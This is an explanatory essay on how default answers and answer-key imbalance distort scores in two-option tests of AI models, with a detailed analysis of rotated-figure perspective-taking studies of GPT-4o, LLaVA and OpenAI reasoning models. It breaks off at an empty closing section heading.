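# Default answers in two-option tests of AI models: how to detect and correct them in perception tasks

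## What a default answer is and how it affects a two-option score

Many tests of AI models offer exactly two answers. For example, a model may have to say whether an arrow in a picture points left or right, or whether a clip runs forward or backward. If the model may not decline to answer, the format is a two-option forced choice. The score is usually the share of correct answers, and readers usually compare it with the 50% they expect from guessing. That comparison can mislead when the model has a default answer, an answer it gives most of the time when the evidence does not settle the question, whichever answer is right.

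Suppose a model says "left" on 90% of items, whatever the picture shows. Its accuracy is 0.9 on items where "left" is correct (A1) and 0.1 on items where "right" is correct (A2), so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 0.5. Its discrimination score, A1 + A2 − 1, is 0. This score is 0 when answers do not depend on which option is correct and 1 when all answers are correct. Its label pull, A1 − A2, is 0.8. Label pull is positive when a model leans toward the first answer and negative when it leans toward the second.

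The list of correct answers is the answer key, and a key is balanced when each answer is correct equally often. Suppose this one is 70% "left". In every hundred items the model gets 63 of the 70 "left" items and 3 of the 30 "right" ones, so it scores 66%. On a key that is 30% "left", the same model scores 34%. In general,

accuracy = πA1 + (1 − π)A2

where π is the share of items whose answer is the first option. A little rearranging gives

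accuracy = balanced accuracy + (π − ½)(A1 − A2)

and the second term holds the whole effect of the key. It disappears if the key is balanced or if the label pull is zero. A model that always says "left" has A1 = 1 and A2 = 0, which leaves accuracy = π. It is right on every "left" item and on nothing else, so it scores exactly that answer's share of the key.

| Invented model | A1 | A2 | Balanced accuracy | Discrimination score | Label pull | Score, key 70% "left" | Score, key 30% "left" |
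|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "left" on 90% of items | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 66% | 34% |
| Always says "left" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 70% | 30% |
| Flips a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Some skill, no lean | 0.66 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.32 | 0 | 66% | 66% |
| Some skill, leans "left" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 75% | 55% |
| Mostly reads the arrow backward | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | −0.80 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

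On the 70% key, the model that ignores the picture and the model with some skill and no lean both score 66%.

Real answer keys can be far more lopsided than this. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built partly from a bird dataset that records 312 traits per photograph as present or absent. The researchers rewrote the questions because most traits are absent from any one bird, so a model that always answered "no" would do well. The effect also occurs in questions with more than two answers. Half of the benchmark's images for naming organisms show chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, so always answering "Chordata" scores 50% on the question about phylum. Three of the 18 open-weight models tested scored lower.

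Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a different kind of task, in which a model acts as a judge and flags answers that break a safety rule. Only 8.3% of their examples were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers; a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). By the formula above, a judge that never flagged anything would have had a plain accuracy of about 92%, higher than either. The discrimination score has an older name in medical statistics, Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is J rescaled as (J + 1)/2.

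### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

A1 and A2 describe what a model did, and signal detection theory offers an explanation of how they could arise. Psychologists and engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for judgments from noisy evidence. Suppose every picture produces a single number inside the observer, which measures the evidence for "left". Pictures of left-pointing arrows produce higher numbers on average than pictures of right-pointing arrows, but the numbers vary from picture to picture, and the two distributions overlap. The observer answers "left" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off.

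A "left" answer to a left-pointing arrow is a hit, and a "left" answer to a right-pointing arrow is a false alarm. The hit rate H is therefore A1, the false-alarm rate F is 1 − A2, and the discrimination score is H − F. The theory replaces these rates with two other quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative c means the observer needs little evidence to say "left". For the invented model, H and F are both 0.9, so d′ is 0 and c is −1.28.

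*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through an example of an observer whose distributions lie two standard deviations apart, with the cut-off half a standard deviation below the midpoint. The hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%, which correspond to d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. If the same observer's cut-off moves down to c = −2, the hit rate rises to 99.9%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 84%. Balanced accuracy is then 58%, compared with 84% for a neutral cut-off applied to the same evidence.

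Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the answer key, but it may not remove the effect of the default, depending on how the model fails. If a model reads a share g of the pictures perfectly and says "left" with a fixed probability on the rest, its discrimination score is g whatever that probability is, so the default doesn't affect it. If the evidence is graded, as signal detection theory supposes, a strong default lowers the score even though the model can tell the pictures apart just as well. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to tell which account is correct.

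The formula for d′ also assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption cannot be tested with two-answer data; testing it requires graded ratings. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models answering factual questions, using the average log-probability of the model's own answer as the evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. Factual recall is very different from judging arrows, but the result is a reason to report A1 and A2 next to any d′, because d′ shifts with the cut-off when the spreads differ.

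There is a practical snag as well. A model with a strong default often produces a hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, and z is then infinite. A common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. With 50 items of each kind, a model that always says "left" then gets d′ = 0 and c = −2.33. (Psychologists would call this whole set-up a yes/no task. They keep "forced choice" for trials that show both stimuli together and ask which one is the signal.)

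Two models can have similar balanced accuracy but opposite default answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test of whether a model should call an external tool. Two models from 2024, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, and they separated the two kinds of example about equally well. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Because the models erred in opposite directions, the same correction would help one and hurt the other.

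### How a language model produces its answer

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Models that accept pictures convert the picture into further entries in the same sequence. A stack of layers computes an internal state for each position, and the state at the last position yields a score for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

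p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i (nothing to do with the z above) and T is a setting called temperature.

A decoding method then picks one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities to pieces of different lengths. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the pieces, so a longer piece is more likely to be hit. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Before the throw, a low temperature makes the long pieces longer, and a high temperature makes the lengths more even.

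Lowering the sampling temperature can turn a slight preference for one answer into a complete default, even though the model's underlying probabilities stay the same. If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4 on every picture it cannot read, it will answer "left" on those pictures 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, 98% at 0.1, and 100% under greedy decoding. Rayeed and colleagues used greedy decoding for all 18 of their models, and so do many benchmarks, because it makes results reproducible.

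Our invented 90% could therefore arise in two ways. The model might sample its answers, with a 0.9 probability of "left" on each picture, or it might use greedy decoding and always answer "left" on nine pictures in ten and "right" on the tenth. A repeat, meaning a fresh run of exactly the same item, distinguishes the two because answers to a single picture vary under sampling but not under greedy decoding. Models that write out their reasoning first complicate this, because the final answer then depends on which line of reasoning was sampled.

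Changing the temperature can weaken or strengthen a model's lean toward its default answer, but it doesn't remove the lean, because the more probable answer stays more probable. Cacioli expected temperature to move only the criterion (the cut-off between the two answers), but found that it also changed sensitivity.

### Guessing, wrong rules and favourite words

Guessing with a fair coin and giving a default answer both produce a balanced accuracy near 50% and a discrimination score near 0, but only the default answer produces a label pull. A model with nothing to go on may not guess at random. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested a related behavior by asking models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2 of 100 separate calls, and the highest available temperature made almost no difference.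 Like Gemini, seven other models almost never answered "1" when the stated probability was below 50% and almost always did when it was above 50%. On a question about assigning a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes, all five models tested correctly worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never answered "A".

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times per item at temperature 1 and without written reasoning. Their randomness index is 1 when choices are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall on one option. With pictures and English instructions, the index ranged from 0.68 for Grok 4 Fast to 0.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose to 0.47 when the instructions were in Chinese. The models date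 from 2025 and early 2026, and choosing among equivalent options is not the same task as judging a blurred picture. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that a model that is guessing will choose each of two options half the time.

A consistent wrong rule leaves a different trace. A model that takes an arrow's tail for its head is wrong about both kinds of item, so the discrimination score falls below zero while the label pull can stay near zero. Reversing all its answers would repair it. Reversing the answers of a model that nearly always says "left" merely produces one that nearly always says "right". Rayeed and colleagues found such a pattern when they asked whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. In the hardest pairs, the different animals looked alike and the photographs of the same animal did not. Seventeen of 18 models had a negative d′, which suggests that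 they were judging by general resemblance. (A wrong rule does not always show itself this clearly. If it happens to yield "left" on most of a test's items, A1 and A2 will look like those of a default.)

A default and a reversed reading can also occur together. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had four commercial models judge whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. With each of five prompts, every model called at most 16% of the AI messages "AI", so all four had a strong default of "human". He also used the models' confidence ratings to compute how often an AI message ranked as more AI-like than a human one, where 50% is chance. Depending on the prompt, the figure was 69% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude therefore had usable evidence despite its default answer, while GPT-5.4-mini tended to rank the messages in reverse. Laubrock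 notes that a bias toward "human" shifts only the criterion and cannot by itself push sensitivity below chance.

Finally, a model may favour a particular word, or whichever option comes first, and in a test with fixed wording either preference looks like a default about the content. *Failure to Mix* reports both effects in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was told to pick between two words with equal probability. The model chose "sun" more often than "moon", and across eleven pairs it chose the designated word in each pair 75.5% of the time when that word came first and 62.6% when it came second. Swapping the options is the basic check. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) applies it to models that describe their choice between two social groups as random. Picking the same group after every swap scores 100%, picking the same position scores 0%, and a random choice scores 50%. Most scores were above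 50%.

The criterion c cannot separate these causes because it combines their effects in one number. When Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant "use the tool", they found that four of 16 models had seemed biased against using the tool mostly because they favoured the word "No". The other twelve were still biased against using it. Huang (2026) observes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a yes/no question ties together the word, its place in the list and the verdict it expresses. Separating their effects requires several versions of the question.

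### When a default answer is reasonable

None of this makes a default answer a defect in itself. If seven arrows in ten really do point left and a picture is unreadable, "left" is the best available answer. With readable but weak evidence, the best policy is still to lean. Under the equal-variance assumption, the cut-off that gets the most answers right is

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

so the lean should grow as one answer becomes more common, and also as the evidence gets weaker. For π = 0.7 and d′ = 1, the best c is −0.85. An observer who adopts it gets 75% right, against 69% with a neutral cut-off. Costs matter too: someone who would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a tumour has good reason to set a low cut-off.

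A model's leaning toward one answer may come from its training data, where the mix of answers need not match the mix in the test. Telling the model the true proportions may not fix this. Laubrock stated a base rate in the prompt and compared the change in the models' answers with that of an ideal observer. Models with only pretraining adjusted too little, and most of the versions further trained as assistants adjusted too much.

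Even an optimal default can make a score misleading. The observer who gets 75% right does so with 91% on the "left" items and 36% on the "right" ones. Always answering "left" would have scored 70%, so 75% shows less skill than a comparison with the usual 50% suggests. With equal numbers of "left" and "right" items, the same way of answering would score 64%.

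## GPT-4o and the figure turned by 90 and 135 degrees

In *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024), the University of Washington psychologists Leonard, Woodard and Murray tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text, could work out how a scene looks to someone inside it. Each picture showed an object and a human figure, and the figure's direction varied between pictures. The researchers reported that GPT-4o began to struggle when the figure was turned about 90° away from the viewer's direction. At 90° and 135°, it tended to answer "left" when choosing between left and right, and "6" or "W" when reading a symbol. They interpreted this tendency as a default answer. That explanation fits the results at 90° well but does not fully account for those at 135°. We also cannot tell from the repeated runs how strong the tendency was, because of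 one sampling setting.

### Three tasks and eight angles

Developmental psychologists divide perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 means knowing whether another person can see a thing, which children manage by about age two. Level 2 means knowing how the thing looks from that person's position. It first appears at about age four and keeps improving into young adulthood. In an earlier experiment by Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), people took longer to answer Level 2 questions the further the figure was turned from their own viewpoint, but the angle made no difference to Level 1 questions. The usual explanation is that people mentally rotate the scene, or themselves, until the two views line up, and a bigger turn takes longer.

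Leonard and colleagues built one Level 1 task and two Level 2 tasks. In the Level 1 task, GPT-4o had to decide whether a cube was in front of the figure or behind it. In one Level 2 task, it had to decide whether the cube was to the figure's left or right. In the other, it had to decide whether the figure would read a 6 or a 9 on the cube, or, in some pictures, an M or a W.

Angular disparity is the angle between the direction a pictured person faces and the viewer's line of sight. At 0° the figure has its back to the viewer, and at 180° it faces the viewer. The researchers used eight angles in steps of 45°, so 225°, 270° and 315° are the mirror images of 135°, 90° and 45°. Each task had 16 kinds of trial, two at every angle, and each of the two answers was correct on one of them, so the answer key was balanced at each angle.

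The researchers sent each image to GPT-4o ten times and told it to choose one of the two answers "from the perspective of the person". They also gave the Level 2 tasks to a small number of people and timed them. The people's response times formed a bell-shaped curve that peaked at 180°, as in the earlier experiment.

On the Level 1 task GPT-4o was nearly perfect at six of the eight angles. It did badly at 0°, probably because the figure's body hid one of the shapes. It also did badly at 315°, which the researchers found harder to explain, since it did very well on the mirror-image view at 45°. (Their conference paper of the following year, *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning* (2025), describes the Level 1 performance of the same version of GPT-4o as perfect and does not mention these exceptions.)

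On the Level 2 tasks, GPT-4o leaned toward one answer at 90° and 135° "in either direction", which covers four of the eight angles. Leonard and colleagues suggest that judging from the viewer's position made GPT-4o uncertain, which led to "a default to one response over another". They don't report how often it gave each answer. Those counts can't be worked out from accuracy by angle, because always answering "left" and guessing at random would both average 50%.

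### Where the cube appears in the picture

A little geometry shows when a viewer-based judgment ought to be uncertain. Put the figure in the middle of the picture and a cube at distance r on the figure's right. If the figure has turned by an angle θ, the cube's sideways position in the picture is

x = r cos θ

where positive values lie to the viewer's right. The other part of the displacement, r sin θ, runs toward the viewer or away. A cube on the figure's left has the same x with the opposite sign. (Perspective changes the apparent distances but not which side the cube is on.)

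An egocentric answer is correct from the viewer's position when the question asks about the pictured person's. The table compares a model that always answers egocentrically with one that always answers "left".

| Angular disparity, either direction | cos θ | Where a cube on the figure's right appears | Accuracy of egocentric answers | Accuracy of always "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | Right | 100% | 50% |
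| 45° | 0.71 | Right | 100% | 50% |
| 90° | 0 | Middle, nearer or farther than the figure | No egocentric answer | 50% |
| 135° | −0.71 | Left | 0% | 50% |
| 180° | −1 | Left | 0% | 50% |

At 90° the cube is in line with the figure, so a model that relies only on which side of the picture the cube is on has no basis for choosing. A default answer should appear here, and the researchers' explanation works for this angle.

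This explanation works less well at 135°. The cube is as far from the middle as it was at 45°, only on the opposite side, and GPT-4o had no comparable trouble at 45°. A purely egocentric model should therefore not be uncertain. It would get both kinds of picture wrong, answering "right" when the cube was on the figure's left and "left" when it was on the figure's right. Its discrimination score would be −1 and its label pull 0, whereas a model that always answered "left" would score 0 and 1 respectively.

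LLaVA-1.5-13B, a smaller open model, shows the purely egocentric pattern. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, tested it on a perspective-taking benchmark from the same research project. It was right on 100% of the items in which the figure's left and right matched the viewer's, and on 0% of those in which they were reversed. Its overall score was 50%, the same as it would get by always answering "left".

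The 2025 conference paper changes the researchers' earlier description of GPT-4o. It attributes "strong egocentric biases" to both GPT-4o and LLaVA, with sharp drops in accuracy at 90° and 270°, and no longer mentions a default. The two descriptions imply different answers at 135°, where egocentric answers would all be wrong and a constant "left" would be right half the time. Later work on perspective-taking, including *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), cites the 2024 experiment, and newer rotated-figure tests make the two patterns easier to distinguish.

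### Sideways symbols

Likewise, a symbol that is upright for the figure appears to the viewer turned by roughly the angular disparity. At 180°, a 6 looks like a 9 and an M looks like a W. At 90°, each symbol lies on its side. At 135°, a 6 is only 45° away from looking like an upright 9, so an egocentric reader should mistake it for a 9.

Leonard and colleagues also tried an open prompt that did not tell GPT-4o which letters or numbers to choose from. For pictures turned by around 90°, it often answered "E" and "0". An M or a W on its side looks something like an E, and a sideways 6 or 9 can pass for a 0, so GPT-4o was evidently reading the symbols as they appeared in the picture. When the usual prompt forced it to choose between M and W, or between 6 and 9, neither option matched what it read near 90°, and something other than the shape must have determined its answer.

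This is good evidence for a default at 90°, but the pictures still contained the information needed to answer. If an M and a W are both turned onto their sides in the same direction, one has its points to the right, like an E, and the other has them to the left. A viewer who noticed this and the direction the figure faced could work out the answer. The result also does not extend to 135°, where the symbols are much closer to upside down than to sideways. The researchers report no open version of the left/right task, which might have drawn answers such as "in front of the person" at 90°.

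### Why "left", "6" and "W"?

A consistent preference for either the first or the second option in the prompt cannot explain all three of GPT-4o's favoured answers. *Failures in Perspective-Taking of Multimodal AI Systems*, a UniReps blog version of the study, gives a separate prompt for each pair of answers: "left or right", "6 or 9" and "M or W". The favoured answers "left" and "6" come first, but "W" comes second.

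The order of the options could still have contributed. For example, GPT-4o might have had a mild preference for first options and a stronger one for "W". The study always listed the answers in the same order, so its results can't separate a preference for an answer from a preference for its position. Reversing the options to "right or left", "9 or 6" and "W or M" would have shown whether GPT-4o still favored the same answers.

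GPT-4o leaned toward the same answer at mirrored angles, whichever way the figure was turned. This counts against the explanation that the model confuses the side the cube is on with the direction the figure faces. A model that made that mistake would lean toward "left" when the figure faced left, and its lean would reverse when the figure was turned the other way.

### How top_p hides the strength of a lean

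Leonard and colleagues set top_p to 0.5. This parameter controls nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to keep models from picking very unlikely words, which can make the text incoherent. Before choosing a token, the method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least top_p. It then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them.

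According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the interface the researchers used, top_p refers to a share of the probability. The 2024 study's description of the setting in terms of the "top 50% of words" is therefore inaccurate, since a single word can easily have half of the probability.

Suppose GPT-4o gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. "Left" reaches the threshold of 0.5 on its own, so it is the only word in the set, its rescaled probability is 1, and the model answers "left" every time, as it would if "left" had 51% or 99%. When the two answers share all the probability, one of them always has at least half, so a top_p of 0.5 has the same effect as greedy decoding. Changing the temperature doesn't help either. Temperature is applied before top_p in the order that Mistral AI's *Top P* gives for that company's models, and it doesn't change which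 answer is more likely.

Ten runs at this setting therefore can't distinguish a slight preference for one answer from a firm default. Ten runs under ordinary sampling could have, because an answer with a probability of 55% would come up all ten times in only about one series in 400 (0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025), while an answer with a probability of 99% would do so in about nine series out of ten.

The equivalence with greedy decoding no longer holds if other tokens take enough of the probability that neither answer reaches 0.5 alone. If "left" has 45%, "right" has 40% and other words and spellings share the remaining 15%, both answers stay in the set, and "left" comes up about 53% of the time. Variation between runs would therefore have been informative even at this setting, but the study reports only that there was a bias.

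The setting may also help explain the puzzling result at 135°. Suppose a hypothetical model scores the two answers by adding three influences. The side of the picture the cube is on adds cos θ to the correct answer's score, which favours that answer below 90° and the wrong one above it. A weak grasp of the figure's viewpoint adds 0.4 to the correct answer's score at every angle. A bias towards "left" adds 0.5 to the score for "left" whatever the picture shows. The softmax formula, here at temperature 1, converts the difference between the two scores into a probability.

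| Angular disparity | Probability of "left" when "left" is correct | Probability of "left" when "right" is correct | Accuracy, ordinary sampling | Accuracy, top_p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 87% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| 45° | 83% | 35% | 74% | 100% |
| 90° | 71% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| 135° | 55% | 69% | 43% | 50% |
| 180° | 48% | 75% | 36% | 0% |

With top_p at 0.5, this invented model is perfect up to 45°, always says "left" at 90° and 135°, and gives the egocentric answer at 180°. This is close to what Leonard and colleagues describe. They report trouble from 90° onward but mention the lean toward "left" only at 90° and 135°. Yet the model is not especially uncertain at 135°. It gives "left" a higher probability when "left" is wrong (69%) than when it is right (55%), which indicates an egocentric reading. The top_p setting turns both probabilities into 100%, which hides the difference.

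I chose these numbers to reproduce the pattern, and nothing in the study tests them.

 Other combinations would do as well, including some in which GPT-4o really was undecided at 135°.

### Few pictures, many runs

In the left/right task, the lean appeared at four angles, each with two kinds of trial, for a total of eight kinds. With one image of each kind, ten runs of the same eight images produce 80 answers, but at a top_p of 0.5 these may amount to little more than eight distinct observations.

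Eight pictures would be enough to establish an extreme lean. If the details of each picture decided the answer like a coin toss, all eight answers would match less than 1% of the time. Six or more would match about 29% of the time, so a lean of six out of eight could easily be an accident of the pictures. Without the counts, a reader can't tell how strong the lean was. The Level 1 results are some reason for caution, because GPT-4o handled the pictures at 45° but failed on their mirror images at 315°, so individual pictures evidently affected its answers in ways that the angle doesn't explain. The similar leans in the symbol task make a pure accident less likely, though the researchers had not predicted which symbols GPT-4o would favour.

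### What step-by-step instructions changed

In another prompt, Leonard and colleagues told GPT-4o how to solve the left/right task. The model had to identify which way the person was looking relative to the camera, and then which side of the camera's view the cube was on. It then had to reverse that side if the person faced the camera, and keep it if the person faced away.

Accuracy improved significantly at 180° but not at the angles between 90° and 180°. The researchers concluded that language can convey some spatial information but is not precise enough for human-level spatial cognition.

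The instructions fail at 90°, because the figure faces neither toward the camera nor away from it and the cube is on neither side. At 135°, however, the figure is turned partly toward the camera and the cube appears on the reversed side, so reversing it again gives the correct answer. If GPT-4o still failed at 135°, it must have carried out a step incorrectly, perhaps by not recognising that the figure was turned toward the camera.

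The Level 1 task would not have exposed that mistake. A cube in front of the figure has a sideways position of r sin θ, which is the same at 45° and 135°. To answer "in front" or "behind", GPT-4o only needed to see whether the figure faced the left or the right of the picture. In the left/right task, it also had to tell whether the figure was turned away from the camera (45°) or toward it (135°). The 2025 paper treats the Level 1 trials as a check that models can detect the person's facing direction, but they test only part of that ability.

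According to the same paper, the researchers tried several step-by-step prompts and chose this one for its "consistent success across trials". The improvement at 180° may therefore be somewhat larger than an untested prompt of the same kind would give.

### Recovering the missing counts

Counting each answer at each angle, grouped by which answer was correct, would settle several of these questions. If GPT-4o always answered "left" at 135°, "left" would appear in both groups, whereas an egocentric reading would produce the wrong answer in both. The 2024 study links to a dataset of the test images and a public repository, which it says contains the images, the code that queried GPT-4o and the code for the human experiment. Its description of the repository doesn't mention a file of GPT-4o's answers.

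Most researchers can no longer repeat the experiment exactly, because it used the GPT-4o version of May 13, 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed access to that version as ending on October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI listed two later versions of GPT-4o for retirement on January 14, 2027. Until then, anyone with the public images can run those versions through OpenAI's interface and request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. This would show whether "left" had a probability of, say, 55% or 99%, but only in the later versions.

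## Telling a fixed answer from a wrong rule in rotated-figure tests

A model can score 50% on left/right questions about turned figures in at least three ways: by guessing, by saying "left" every time, or by always answering from the viewer's position. A model that always answers from the viewer's position is following a rule rather than giving a default answer, since its answer changes when the cube moves to the other side of the picture. Researchers often say that such a model "defaults" to the camera's view, which blurs this difference.

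The mirror rule, "swap left and right if the figure faces me", can look much more like skill. Leonard and colleagues stated it in their step-by-step instructions to GPT-4o. How well it works depends on what counts as facing the viewer. A model may swap whenever the figure is turned even partly toward the camera (the broad version below), or only when the figure faces the camera more or less directly (the narrow version).

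The table gives the percentage correct for a cube directly at the figure's side. The first number in each cell is for items whose answer is "left", and the second is for items whose answer is "right".

| Way of answering | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | Average over eight angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% |
| Always "left" | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50% |
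| Egocentric | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | No answer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% |
| Mirror rule, narrow | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | No answer | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 62.5% |
| Mirror rule, broad | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | No answer | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87.5% |

The averages for the three rules include an assumed score of 50% at 90°, where the cube is in line with the figure. The angles 45°, 90° and 135° count twice because each has a mirror image.

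Accuracy at each angle is enough to identify an egocentric model, but distinguishing guessing from a constant answer of "left" requires both numbers in each cell. The narrow mirror rule fits GPT-4o's results with the step-by-step instructions, because the instructions helped at 180° but not at the intermediate angles.

### Four OpenAI models and a figure at any angle

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (March 2026), Jonathan Prunty of the University of Cambridge and colleagues let the figure face any direction instead of eight fixed ones. They generated 15,000 pictures and put 27,000 questions to each of four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are ordinary chat models, while o3 and o4-mini reason at length before answering.

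The pictures show a person in a room from above. At 0° the person faces the top of the picture, and at 180° the bottom. An arrow marks the person's line of sight because the models had trouble working it out in pilot runs. For the left/right questions, a letter or number lies on the floor ahead of the person and slightly to one side.

GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell steadily from 78% to 19% as the angle grew, while o4-mini's dipped at the middle angles and then recovered. Prunty and colleagues read the dip as a sign of mirroring, meaning that the reasoning models could swap left and right for a person facing the opposite way but couldn't handle the angles in between.

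The layout of the pictures lets us calculate what each rule would score. The symbols lay inside a 60° cone, so none was more than 30° from straight ahead. If the person faces the right edge of the picture, a symbol ahead of them is on the right of the picture whether it is to their left or their right. An egocentric model answers "right" both times and gets half of the items correct. It gets both positions correct only when the person's turn is smaller than the symbol's offset, and both wrong only when the turn is within that offset of 180°. The table assumes an offset of 20°, with all angles equally common.

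| | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted: coin or constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted: egocentric | 72% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| Predicted: broad mirror rule | 72% | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

Both GPT-4o models' results are close to the egocentric prediction. The results for o4-mini follow the pattern the mirror rule predicts but are 8 to 16 points higher in every band, so the model probably had some further skill. The results for o3 are harder to interpret because about 11% of its responses to a simpler control question, about the left and right of the image itself, were not valid answers. Invalid responses lower accuracy whatever rule a model follows.

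The mirror rule may not explain the whole dip, either. When the researchers asked o4-mini whether the symbol was in front of the person or behind, its accuracy across the four bands was 99%, 82%, 84% and 97%. That question doesn't require swapping left and right, so o4-mini may have had trouble telling which way a sideways figure was facing.

### The missing answer counts

In the two middle bands, a constant answer, an egocentric answer and the mirror rule all predict 50%, but they differ in which word the model gives. When the symbols are no more than 30° off to the side, each produces a single word for both positions of the symbol, as follows.

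| Way of answering | Facing right, 60° | Facing right, 120° | Facing left, 60° | Facing left, 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | left | left | left | left |
| Egocentric | right | right | left | left |
| Broad mirror rule | right | left | left | right |

An experimenter who tested only right-facing figures at 60° could easily mistake an egocentric model for one with a default answer of "right". Adding left-facing figures would expose the mistake. (In the 2024 experiment by Leonard and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured the same word at mirrored angles, which is the pattern in the first row.)

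The appendix to Prunty and colleagues' paper reports accuracy by angle band and the full regression results, but not how often each model answered "left" or "right", so the label pull can't be calculated. If the two answers were correct equally often, accuracy still limits it. A1 and A2 can't be negative, so the label pull can't exceed A1 + A2 in either direction, and that sum is twice the balanced accuracy. GPT-4o's 19% accuracy in the last band limits its label pull there to between −0.38 and 0.38, which rules out a strong default at those angles. But o3's 50% between 90° and 135° is compatible with any label pull from −1 to 1.

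Pooling the two facing directions can hide other differences. When asked what was in front of the person or visible to them, GPT-4o and o4-mini did worse at sideways angles if the person faced right than if the person faced left. Neither the egocentric rule nor the mirror rule predicts this difference, because both treat the two directions alike. A default answer about the person's direction would predict it. For example, a model that took every unclear figure to be facing left would confuse front and behind for right-facing figures but get left-facing ones right. Counting the directions the models named in the control questions could test this explanation.

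*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) proposes a consistency check that needs no answer key. For any picture, the probability that a model accepts "to the left" and the probability that it accepts "to the right" should add up to 1. A model that agrees with everything gets 2 and fails. An egocentric model passes, but so does a model that always places the object on the left, so the check can't tell a wrong rule from a fixed answer. Reflecting the picture from left to right can separate them, because a constant "left" stays the same while egocentric, mirror-rule and correct answers all reverse.

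### One model, several rules

A model may follow different rules in different tasks. Prunty and colleagues also asked which number or letter the person would see, with the symbol turned so that the person could read it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 7% as the angle grew, which would happen if the model read the symbol as it appeared in the picture. GPT-4o was right 32% of the time at the smallest angles and 54% at the largest. It may have turned some symbols over merely because the question mentioned another person, even when that person shared the viewer's orientation.

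Another of their experiments shows more directly what the models did when they were wrong. A director stands behind a shelf and asks for an object, such as the rightmost book "from my point of view". The model answers with a grid cell, so the position of a wrong choice helps show what kind of error it made. All the models except o3 tended to make egocentric errors, picking objects toward the side that matched the words from their own position. When both parties could see all the relevant objects, o4-mini got 19% of these left/right requests correct, compared with 95% when the director said "from your point of view". It had scored 80% in the rotated-figure test when the person was close to facing the opposite way, so it evidently did not apply the mirror rule to the shelf.

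### What orientation tokens changed in LLaVA

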